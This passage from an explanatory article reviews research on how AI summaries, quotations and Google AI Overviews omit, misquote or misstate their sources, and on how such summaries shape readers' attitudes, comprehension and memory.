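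Glassman, who had run the search, opened the source. The line just before the excerpt gave a figure for women under 35, which was higher than any figure Google had shown. Someone who sees only the excerpt has to guess the missing figure, and will probably guess low because most people don't meet many twins. The list then seems to confirm that older women have twins far more often, although the rates on the full page do not rise with age.

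Like the machine-written answer, the excerpt gave no sign that the rates came only from assisted reproduction. It was copied correctly, but it appeared under a question from Google that the passage did not answer. The opening sentences of a news article usually include their context, but this excerpt began partway down a list and left out the list's explanation.

Glassman's other search, for how much folate to take daily in pregnancy, went better by luck. Google returned two extracted answers, and one dose was ten times the other, a difference too large to overlook, so she opened both pages. The smaller dose, 400 micrograms, was a recommendation from 1992, and the passage didn't indicate whether it still applied. The larger was only for pregnancies at higher risk of neural tube defects, which affect the baby's brain or spine. If Google had shown only one answer, a woman at ordinary risk might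 have taken ten times the dose she needed, or a woman at high risk only a tenth of it.

The two answers about twins gave the same percentages from the same website in slightly different formats, so a hurried searcher could mistake them for independent confirmation. Nothing on the results page prompted a closer look, and people often have trouble noticing what a machine has left out. When Glassman followed the link, the browser scrolled to the copied passage and highlighted it, which helped her notice the lines around it.

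### Reading each sentence separately

Readers may be partly to blame for these errors. On this view, an extract is a set of separate quotations, so "to clean up the trash" need not continue the fragment before it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal acknowledge this view but judge each summary as a whole, with its sentences in their original order, as earlier research on the coherence of extracts had done.

Reading each sentence separately does fix the worst of the Everest extracts, because "More than 200 climbers have died" is true on its own. It also weakens the false impression in the steak-contest summary, since "wasn't even close" no longer seems to be about the football players, although the reader still doesn't learn who won.

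However, reading each sentence separately doesn't help with the most common problems in the study, the two incomplete types (15.4% and 10.7%), because it can't supply the missing context. It can also turn an incorrect coreference into an incomplete one. Someone who reads "That's why an experienced climbing group..." on its own no longer gets a wrong reason, but still doesn't get the right one. Even applied strictly, the rule could clear up at most the 5% of summaries that were plainly wrong and some of the 4.9% that misled in other ways.

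This view explains the search answers even less well. Each was a single passage, so the searcher had nothing to join wrongly, yet each could mislead when read alone. In the folate example, reading two excerpts together exposed the problem.

A writer could instead edit each sentence to make sense on its own, for example by changing "They judged the bridge safe" to "The engineers judged the bridge safe". Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote a small program that replaced a misplaced reference with the name the article first used for the same thing. It repaired 16 of the 28 cases it tried. Such repairs add words, so the summary is no longer a pure extract, and they cannot restore a missing fact such as the use of assisted reproduction. A writer could also highlight the chosen sentences inside the full text, where readers can still see the surrounding sentences.

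### Quotations by current models

The older programs pasted in selected passages, so the copying itself was reliable. A chatbot that quotes a source usually generates the quotation anew, and can get it wrong. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or their attribution. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini.

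Some quotations were invented, and others kept the meaning but changed the words. A union leader had told the BBC that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity changed this to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. The BBC and EBU also give an example in which the meaning changed. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's quotation about Turkey ended with criteria that "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a judgement on the country. ChatGPT quoted the words "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed them to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

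An earlier BBC study, which Nieman Lab covered, found that 13% of quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. The later study counted answers rather than quotations, so the two figures don't show whether the assistants had improved.

Newer models copy far more accurately when they are given the source and told to quote it exactly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation, and 11 of the 14 did so for more than 90% of their claims.

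Quoting enough was the harder task. Another model judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim, and two human checkers mostly agreed with its judgments on a sample of 70. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
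| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 copied every quotation exactly, but for most of its claims the quotations left out part of the support. It wrote, for example, that a patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation starts mid-sentence, with "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin", so a doctor who read it alone would not learn which patients it covers or when they should start.

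A claim fails this test if its quotations miss a single detail, and 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support. Longer claims are harder to support fully, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse on claims of similar length. Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that the models had read. When a model searched those sections again for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Its main fault was therefore cutting the quotations too short. Explicitly telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them but did not fully solve the problem.

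Short quotations and highlights can be more misleading if readers take them as proof. *HoT* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 students checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. When the facts an answer relied on were highlighted, students worked about 15 seconds faster per answer, but they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, and the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right.

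### Which sentences a model picks

Whether an extract misleads through selection depends on what the program leaves out. One way to examine a program's choices is to compare them with readers' own highlights. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 web pages, each marked by at least 12 people on a social highlighting site. Both researchers work for Glasp, a company that offers such a service. GPT-5.4 ranked each page's sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

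That fifth contained 38.4% of the sentences that readers had marked most often, compared with 19.9% of unmarked sentences of similar length and position. The comparison matches length and position because readers mark long sentences and early ones more often, so a program that just took the start of each page would otherwise score well. The gap of 18.5 percentage points was close to the 18 points a single human reader achieved. A word-counting method from 1958 reached 9 points.

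Newer models are only a little better at picking the sentences that readers highlight, as Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) found in *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?*. They scored rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the most-highlighted sentences near the top. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models released by October 2026, scored 0.374. Listing the sentences in page order scored 0.25, and a small model trained on readers' highlights scored 0.435. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored lower when asked for the sentences a typical reader would highlight instead of the most important ones.

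These scores measure popularity among one site's users, so they cannot show how often an extract would mislead. A line explaining that all the figures come from assisted reproduction might attract few highlights, even though it is the line a reader asking about twins most needs.

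## How often do current summaries misstate their sources?

Published error rates for AI summaries and answers range from under 1% to over 80%. The systems differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from what researchers counted as an error. For example, 30% of the extracts Zhang, Wan and Bansal examined had some kind of problem, but only about 5% were plainly wrong.

### What a rate counts

The abstractive bridge summary reads: "Cyclists cannot use the Mill Lane footbridge until October because of rust, and the county may pay half of the £240,000 repair bill." It makes about four claims: the ban, its cause, the cost and the county's offer. The source never gives the cause, so one claim in four lacks support, or one in five if the ban and its end date count as separate claims. The share of summaries with an error is 100%, because this is the only summary and it has one. If only serious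 errors count, the rate is probably zero, since almost any reader would infer the rust anyway.

A summary can make a true claim that its source doesn't support, so a study that only checks whether claims are true may miss errors that comparing them with the source would catch.

Even when few claims are wrong, many summaries can contain an error. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary of *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 2% of claims wrong, about 18% of ten-claim summaries and 45% of thirty-claim summaries contain an error. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that misidentifies the person a document is about will get several claims wrong. Fewer summaries therefore contain an error than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more errors.

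### Answers to news questions

The most quoted figure is probably 45%, the share of AI assistants' answers about the news that had at least one significant problem in the EBU and BBC study, which also checked the assistants' quotations. In May and June 2025, the 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists rated over 3,000 answers, and the main figures are based on the 2,709 answers to those shared questions. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". When smaller problems were included, 81% of the answers had at least one.

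Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing problem, even if everything in it was right. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and the other three assistants had them in 15 to 24%. Without Gemini, the 45% falls to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18 to 22%.

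The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind* (2025), overstates the result by giving 45% as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. The 45% includes accurate answers with missing links, which don't misrepresent anything.

The assistants in the study had to find their own sources as well as summarise them, so an error could come from a bad search, an old page or a misreading of a good one. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Someone who pastes today's article into a chatbot and asks for a summary is much less likely to meet this kind of error.

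Other errors did misstate the source. Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer thought this error was unfair enough to the police that it would have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it.

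The study's appendix allows a rough estimate of how common such misstatements were. The journalists found a significant inaccuracy in how the assistant reproduced cited reporting from their own organisation in 288 answers, about 11% of the total. The real rate is probably higher, because this count leaves out misstatements of other outlets' articles and some answers didn't use the broadcaster's reporting at all. But the journalists were rating the use of their own organisations' articles, which may have made them strict. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, and project teams checked every problem they rated significant.

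The study could compare results over time only for the BBC's answers, because the BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% and context problems from 22% to 13%. The comparison is loose, partly because the first round used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones, which would understate the progress. The organisers also had to fix the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking news, which assistants handle badly. This would overstate the progress.

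These figures are now old. They date from when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a repeat had probably not appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 results.

### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

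AI Overviews are the machine-written answers that Google places above its search results. About one in nine of their claims lacks support in the pages they cite, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches and automatically collected the 7,583 overviews that resulted. News coverage such as *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported the finding in November 2026.

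A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single factual claims and rewrote each one to make sense by itself. It then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Relation of cited pages to the claim | Example of a claim | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
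| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with one another | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

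The last three labels make up the 11.0% reported in headlines. Most of these claims are labeled "omitted", a confusing name for claims that the cited pages don't mention. They may well be true. The 2.7% that a cited page contradicts are more worrying, because a reader who sees only the overview can't detect the contradiction.

Two graduate students, one of them Xu, checked 100 of the labels by hand, 20 of each kind. Grok's label matched theirs in 98 cases and was too favorable in the other two.

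Some of the 11% is an artefact of the method. Overviews about the weather took live values from Google's data feeds, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited pages. They also did not download social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. Other choices were lenient. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the reader would have clicked on a different one. Vague claims also passed, and counting them as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

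The results look worse per overview, as only 41.9% were fully supported. Overviews averaged 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of 13-claim overviews would have no unsupported claims. The actual share is higher partly because overviews vary in length, but unsupported claims also seem to cluster, since 64 overviews had no supported claims.

Support was highest for health questions, at 94.8%. Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited pages and how well those pages supported the claims, so better sources alone would not solve the problem. More than half of the searches were about sport, and all were trending at the time, so the rates for everyday questions may differ.

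The study covers only one point in time. The AI company Oumi measured change over time for *The New York Times* by analysing 4,326 Google searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. The share of answers both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google says Oumi's study has "serious holes".

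Oumi's figures deserve some caution for other reasons. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) explains that companies like Oumi use their own AI to check the answers, and that Google may give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart. The sources are not always reliable either. One Wikipedia page that an overview cited gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year of the Bob Marley Museum. Still, Oumi's finding that about half of the overviews contained unsupported facts is close to the 58% in Xu and colleagues' data.

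### Summaries that specialists checked

Doctors and programmers can find errors that a general reader, or a program that checks claims one by one, might miss. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short literature review on one clinical question. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and summarized the relevant abstracts. It then answered the same questions using Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 separately.

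Each specialist then judged all four answers to five questions they had not written about, without knowing who or what had written each answer. They started each answer at ten points and took off one for each flaw, so ten minus the average score is roughly the number of flaws they found per answer.

| Writer | Errors of correctness | Missing or incomplete content | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
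| Specialist | 0.86 | 1.14 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 0.88 | 1.60 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.74 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.44 | 2.14 | 6.12 |

Colleagues found nearly one error per summary in the experts' own work, so zero errors is too strict a standard for machines. Sonnet's summaries were about as correct as the experts', and reviewers took off fewer points for invented content in them. Sonnet did not differ significantly from the experts on any score, but the sample was only ten questions and the gap in usefulness was close to significant (p = 0.057).

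The reviewers nevertheless preferred the expert's summary in 26 of 50 cases. They praised the choice of references, clinical judgement and details from the body of a paper. The program could not have supplied those details because it read only abstracts. One reviewer recognised the human summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges. The paper is from 2026, but the models wrote these summaries in early 2025, so the results reflect AI at that time.

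The gap between missing and invented content was larger in a test on software bug reports. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Each summary covered the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens and what should happen. Three people labelled each of these parts as supported, incomplete or fabricated. About 48% of the parts were incomplete and 12% were fabricated, although the model was instructed not to invent anything.

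Nirujan and colleagues count both invented content and omissions as hallucinations, and conclude that over 60% of the parts contain one. If only invented content counts, the rate is 12%. The tight length limits (180 tokens, or as few as 90, where a token is a word or part of one) must have forced some of the omissions. But whatever the cause, a programmer who is missing one of the steps may be unable to reproduce the bug.

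### Why omissions are seldom counted

Three of the four writers in the headache study lost more points for missing content than for errors. Most large studies would have missed this, because checking a summary's claims one by one can't reveal what the summary lacks. Counting omissions requires someone to decide what a reader needed from the source, which takes longer and invites disagreement. Xu and colleagues did not attempt it for the overviews. The nearest equivalent in the EBU and BBC study is the rating for context, which measured whether an answer gave a non-expert enough to understand the matter. Copilot did worst on it, with significant problems in 23% of its answers against 10 to 13% for the others, although it had the fewest quotation errors.

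Xu and colleagues counted both misstatements and omissions when they tested how well Grok had split 100 overviews into claims. The two students who checked its 1,379 claims marked 24 as faulty, half of them because the claim did not make sense on its own, and found none that misstated the overview. But Grok had missed 273 facts, about 17% of those it should have listed, and 62 of the overviews had at least one missing. Although Grok was listing claims rather than summarizing, and its instructions did not ask for brevity, the result shows that a recent model can omit many facts from short texts without misstating any.

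The other two studies of 2026 models with access to the source each measured one kind of error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured inadequate quotations, and Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty. Adding these rates together, or to Peters and Chin-Yee's rates of overgeneralisation, would make no sense, because one sentence can have several of these faults and many of the changes are harmless.

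### A wrong summary under someone else's name

In autumn 2024 Apple began using AI to condense groups of notifications on its newer iPhones into a line or two. That December, a summary of alerts from the BBC News app included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. This was one of three claims in the summary, and the other two, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The model only had to shorten a few headlines, so the error didn't come from a bad search. The summary appeared beside the BBC's logo, as if the BBC had written it.

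The BBC complained. There were other cases, including a summary of *New York Times* alerts that reported Benjamin Netanyahu's arrest when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for him. In January 2025 another summary reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications were summaries. Later that month it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps but kept it for others. News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26 as an option, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

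Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, though he had not used those words.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

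## Do readers notice a wrong summary, and what does it do to them?

The BBC could complain about the notification on Luigi Mangione because its journalists knew what they had written. People who see only a summary don't know what the original said, so they need some other way to catch an error. Glassman and colleagues, whose paper describes the misleading search about twin births, divide the reader's task into three steps: noticing that the machine made a choice, judging whether the choice was right, and recovering if it was wrong.

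Design guidelines for AI products often concentrate on recovery, recommending easy ways to dismiss, edit or undo the output. With a summary, recovery is the easy step, since a reader who knows which sentence is wrong can look up the passage in the source. Noticing and judging an error are harder, for reasons that depend on its type.

### Why the errors are hard to catch

When a summary omits something, nothing on the page shows the reader that it is missing. A spam filter that blocks a genuine message causes the same problem, whereas an advert that gets through is easy to see and delete. Glassman and Kummerfeld both use email accounts that forward everything except suspected spam to a single inbox, and they have been embarrassed to find unanswered messages in the original accounts.

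If a summary about a bridge left out its limit of thirty people, a teacher with a class of forty would see no sign that anything was missing. Even if she suspected an omission, she would have to read the source to find out what it was.

Readers can see a hallucinated claim, but it looks like the sentences around it. Language models produce statistically likely words, so the claims they invent tend to be plausible. Few readers, for example, would question the remark that a limit on numbers is usual for a bridge of this age. Checking an invented claim also takes more work than checking a true one, because one passage is enough to confirm that the source contains a claim, but a reader must go through the whole source to confirm that it doesn't.

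Misrepresentations can also be hard to notice because the source contains something close to them. Someone who looks up the passage finds the same people, numbers and subject, and may take this as confirmation. How much the difference matters depends on what the reader is doing. Glassman and colleagues mention contracts in which "agree to assign" replaces "hereby assign". The original wording transfers a right on signing, while the replacement is only a promise to transfer it later. A lawyer would object at once, but most other people would probably read the two as the same.

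Glassman and colleagues also list five ways people overlook a machine's choices. The last column of the table applies each to an invented summary of the bridge paragraph.

| Why the choice goes unnoticed | Example from Glassman and colleagues | Example from a bridge summary |
|---|---|---|
| The display hides it | A genuine email sits in the spam folder | The limit of thirty people is missing |
| It is visible, but the reader is attending to something else | People watching students pass a ball miss a man in a gorilla suit | "May pay half" has become "will pay half" in the middle of a long paragraph |
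| The reader sees a change but can't tell what changed | The points on a chart all move at once | The reader asks for a shorter version, and the new text replaces the old one |
| It doesn't look like a choice | People who compare two designs comment on the differences and ignore what both share | Every summary from the same tool opens with the cost, so the cost seems to be the main news |
| The reader can't be bothered to consider it | Most people scroll past updated terms and conditions | Dots mark each cut, and the reader never checks what they stand for |

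A reader who notices a choice the program made still needs enough context to judge it. By the strictest definition in the paper, the context is sufficient only if nothing further would change the reader's decision. For a summary, that usually means reading the whole source and remembering both texts well enough to compare them, which uses up the time the summary saved. An explanation of why the program picked a sentence can't replace that context, because it doesn't tell the reader about the subject of the source. Developers also can't use unnoticed errors to train better models, because nobody reports them.

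A second AI could check the first. Glassman and colleagues accept that this may catch more errors, but point out that the checker also makes choices, which the reader then has to check. If 10 of every 100 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones, it will flag 17 claims, nine of which are right, and miss two errors. Only about 2% of the unflagged claims will be wrong, compared with 10% of all the claims, but the reader still has to open the source to find out which of the 17 flagged claims are wrong.

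Checkers have improved since Glassman and colleagues wrote this in 2024. In the study of AI Overviews, Grok's labels nearly always matched those of human checkers, which is good evidence for using a second model to find unsupported claims. It is weaker evidence for using one to find omissions, because Grok overlooked many facts when it listed what the overviews contained. Which omissions matter also depends on the reader. Legal technology companies have piloted AI-written case summaries for judges, and a checker of these summaries would have to predict which circumstances of the offence a particular judge would want to know.

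### How often people open the source

Readers can catch most errors in a search summary only by visiting another page, and few do. Pew Research Center analysed the Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. When the results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. So at most about 9% of visits to results pages with a summary led directly to a page that could have exposed a mistake in it.

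The summaries may not have caused the whole difference between 8% and 15%. Google showed them more often for searches phrased as full questions, which a sentence or two can sometimes answer without a click. The data are also more than a year and a half old. But the low click rate for links inside the summary doesn't depend on that comparison, and it fits what the Reuters Institute found among people who get news from chatbots.

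Readers seem more likely to ask for the original paper after reading the simplest summaries, at least in one experiment. *Know Your Audience* (2024) had participants read machine-written summaries of scientific articles at three levels of complexity. They asked for the original after 56% of the simplest summaries, 48% of those of medium complexity and 54% of the most complex. The difference was clearest among people who knew little about the topic, though not among those who knew the least.

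These figures don't predict everyday behaviour. People can ask for an article with one click and never read it, and participants in a reading study are likely to pay more attention than someone searching on a phone. Even people who open a page may miss what the summary left out. In the twin-birth search, the browser happened to scroll to the right place, but there could have been other relevant context further down that Glassman never saw.

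### Opinions

A summary can also influence readers without containing a false statement. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Yiwei Xu, Dash and colleagues, November 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results about four publicly debated health issues. (Yiwei Xu is not the Xu who studied AI Overviews.) Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one, at the top or in the middle of the page, that emphasised either benefits or harms. Participants then rated their attitude to the issue, how likely they were to act on it and how much they supported related policies.

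The table shows how much the summaries changed people's views compared with the pages that had no summary. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A positive number means a more favourable view. The two figures in brackets are too small to distinguish from chance.

| What people rated | After a summary of benefits | After a summary of harms |
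|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | (0.09) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | (0.04) | −0.23 |

These effects are small. A *d* of 0.25 means that the average person who read about the benefits had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of people who saw no summary, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The gap between people who read about benefits and people who read about harms was roughly twice as large. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in the strength of their effect on any of the three ratings, although the table might suggest that harms persuade better.

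Position mattered less than the presence of a summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues expected a summary at the top of the page to act as an anchor, meaning that readers would rely on it too heavily because they saw it first. A summary at the top shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, though the difference was clear only for harms (*d* = 0.17). Position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. Moving the summary down the page would therefore remove only part of its influence.

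Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the issue and people who trusted AI in general. For summaries of harms, familiarity with the issue made no clear difference to attitudes, but trust in AI strengthened the effect on intentions and policy support. People who know little about an issue are the least likely to notice that a list of benefits leaves out the harms.

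Readers who distrust AI summaries can still be influenced by them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the stronger influence on their decisions about twice as often as their rankings indicated, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. This is a problem for notices that warn readers not to trust AI too much, because these participants were already sceptical and still didn't realise how much the summary had shaped their judgement.

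According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people in a University of California, San Diego study were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one written by a human. The headline's "alarming 60% hallucination rate" refers to a model's answers to questions about the products, not to the summaries.

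### Comprehension

In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) tested four tools on college-aged readers, using passages from the ACT, a US college entrance exam. One tool summarized the passage, one outlined it, one answered questions as a tutor, and one led a discussion by asking questions. The summary improved comprehension for people who had scored low without one and reduced it for people who had scored high.

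Etkin and colleagues analysed their data in three ways. The results for the summary and the discussion tool held in all three analyses. The same pattern appeared for the outline in two and for the tutor in only one. A study that reported only an average for all readers could have missed both effects, because the weaker readers' gains would cancel out the stronger readers' losses.

The likely reason is that summaries leave out details that good comprehension requires. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, a survey of how AI affects people, report that Etkin and colleagues gave this explanation. Suppose a test has ten questions and the summary answers seven of them. Someone who would get nine right from the passage can't get more than seven from the summary without guessing. Someone who would get four from the passage may get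 six from the summary, because it is shorter and plainer. The abstractive bridge summary answers only four of twelve questions about its source, so it would limit any reader to four correct answers without guessing.

If this explanation is right, better models will reduce the harm to strong readers only by fitting more of the needed details into the same space. They can't remove all of it, because any summary of a text without repetition leaves something out. Weaker readers do benefit, and a summary may be the better choice for someone who would otherwise give up on the passage. But those readers are probably also the least able to catch an error by comparing the summary with the source. The experiment did not test summaries with deliberate errors.

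Simpler wording helps too. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people who read simple texts written by GPT understood the science better than people who read complex ones from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. The best evidence came from participants' own summaries of what they had read, which large language models rated as more accurate when the texts were simple. These summaries were also more detailed and concrete, but the kind of text accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in either.

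Readers can understand a text without understanding the research behind it. If the simple version had turned "was associated with" into "lowers", people would have understood a claim the researchers never made. Peters and Chin-Yee found changes of this kind in many summaries, and a test of whether readers follow the text will not detect them.

### Memory

A wrong summary may mislead even people who have already read the article or seen the event for themselves. They can compare the summary with their memory, but that memory can change to fit what they read afterwards, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

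SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the classic 1974 experiments in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to report broken glass, though the films showed none.

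Four years later, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published a series of experiments with 1,242 participants. They showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, then gave some of them false information about the road sign, such as calling a stop sign a yield ("give way") sign. Those people did worse on later tests of what they had seen, especially when the false information came just before the test rather than straight after the slides.

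In September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno repeated this design with AI summaries in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They first checked how well current systems describe such an event. They used two short animated clips of a red car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, identical except for a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words in a factual and neutral style, without speculation.

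SmarterArticles reports that 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Each summary contained seven to 21 mistakes, and on average the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Sixty per cent added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. One said that the pedestrian shifted position but did not enter the road.

The audit covers only two similar clips, two models and one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, older model. We can also learn little from it about summaries of documents, because a program has to recognise what is happening in a video to describe it. A written report of the same accident would contain a sentence about the collision that the program could copy.

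In the second part of the study, a memory experiment, people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and answer 12 two-choice questions. The analysis included 328 of the 331 people who completed both sessions. The important question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among people whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The probability of a gap that large by chance was below one in a thousand.

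The gap of 38.8 percentage points can be read as an estimate of how many people followed the summary, assuming that nobody deliberately contradicted it. People who give whichever sign the summary names will be right after an accurate summary and wrong after a misleading one, while everyone else will give the same answer after either. On these figures, about 39% followed the summary, 45% would have been right with either version, and 16% would have been wrong with either.

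This also means that the accurate summary helped some people who had forgotten the sign. The experiment compared two summaries, so the 83.6% does not measure unaided memory, and part of the gap exists because the accurate summary helped people, not because the misleading one hurt them. SmarterArticles notes that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss, but if the two groups were about the same size, a result that close to 50% could easily be chance.

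It is less clear that the summary changed anybody's memory. Some people may have remembered the sign only vaguely and trusted the text instead. A different test could separate these explanations by offering people the sign they had seen and one that nobody had mentioned, such as a speed limit sign. People who still remembered the real sign would choose it. The distinction matters most for witnesses, because a memory that is still there might come back once the misleading text is removed. For someone who only wants to know what happened, the answer is wrong in either case.

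Telling people the summary came from an AI did not help. The Taiwanese news report 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026) adds that people's familiarity with AI and their trust in it made no difference either. A Russian account, Хусаинов's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), reports the same effect whether people thought a human or a machine had written the text. This agrees with *First Impressions*, where scepticism about AI summaries did not stop people from being swayed by them. It differs from the experiment on attitudes, in which people who trusted AI shifted their attitudes further, perhaps because people can discount a source more easily when forming an opinion than when answering a question about a road sign.

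The study's audit and experiment are less closely connected than the news coverage suggests. To make the misleading summaries, the researchers took AI-written summaries, removed sentences about the details that differed between the clips, and inserted AI-written text from other summaries so that the wrong sign appeared. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a single swapped detail that didn't matter to the story. It did not test whether people forget a collision because the summary leaves it out, which is the error the audit found most often.

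### From a video to a text

Most people who use summaries use them for documents, which they can usually reopen if they forget a part. The participants could not do this with the video. But an article and its summary are both text, which may make it harder to remember which of the two a phrase came from, although the video study can't show this.

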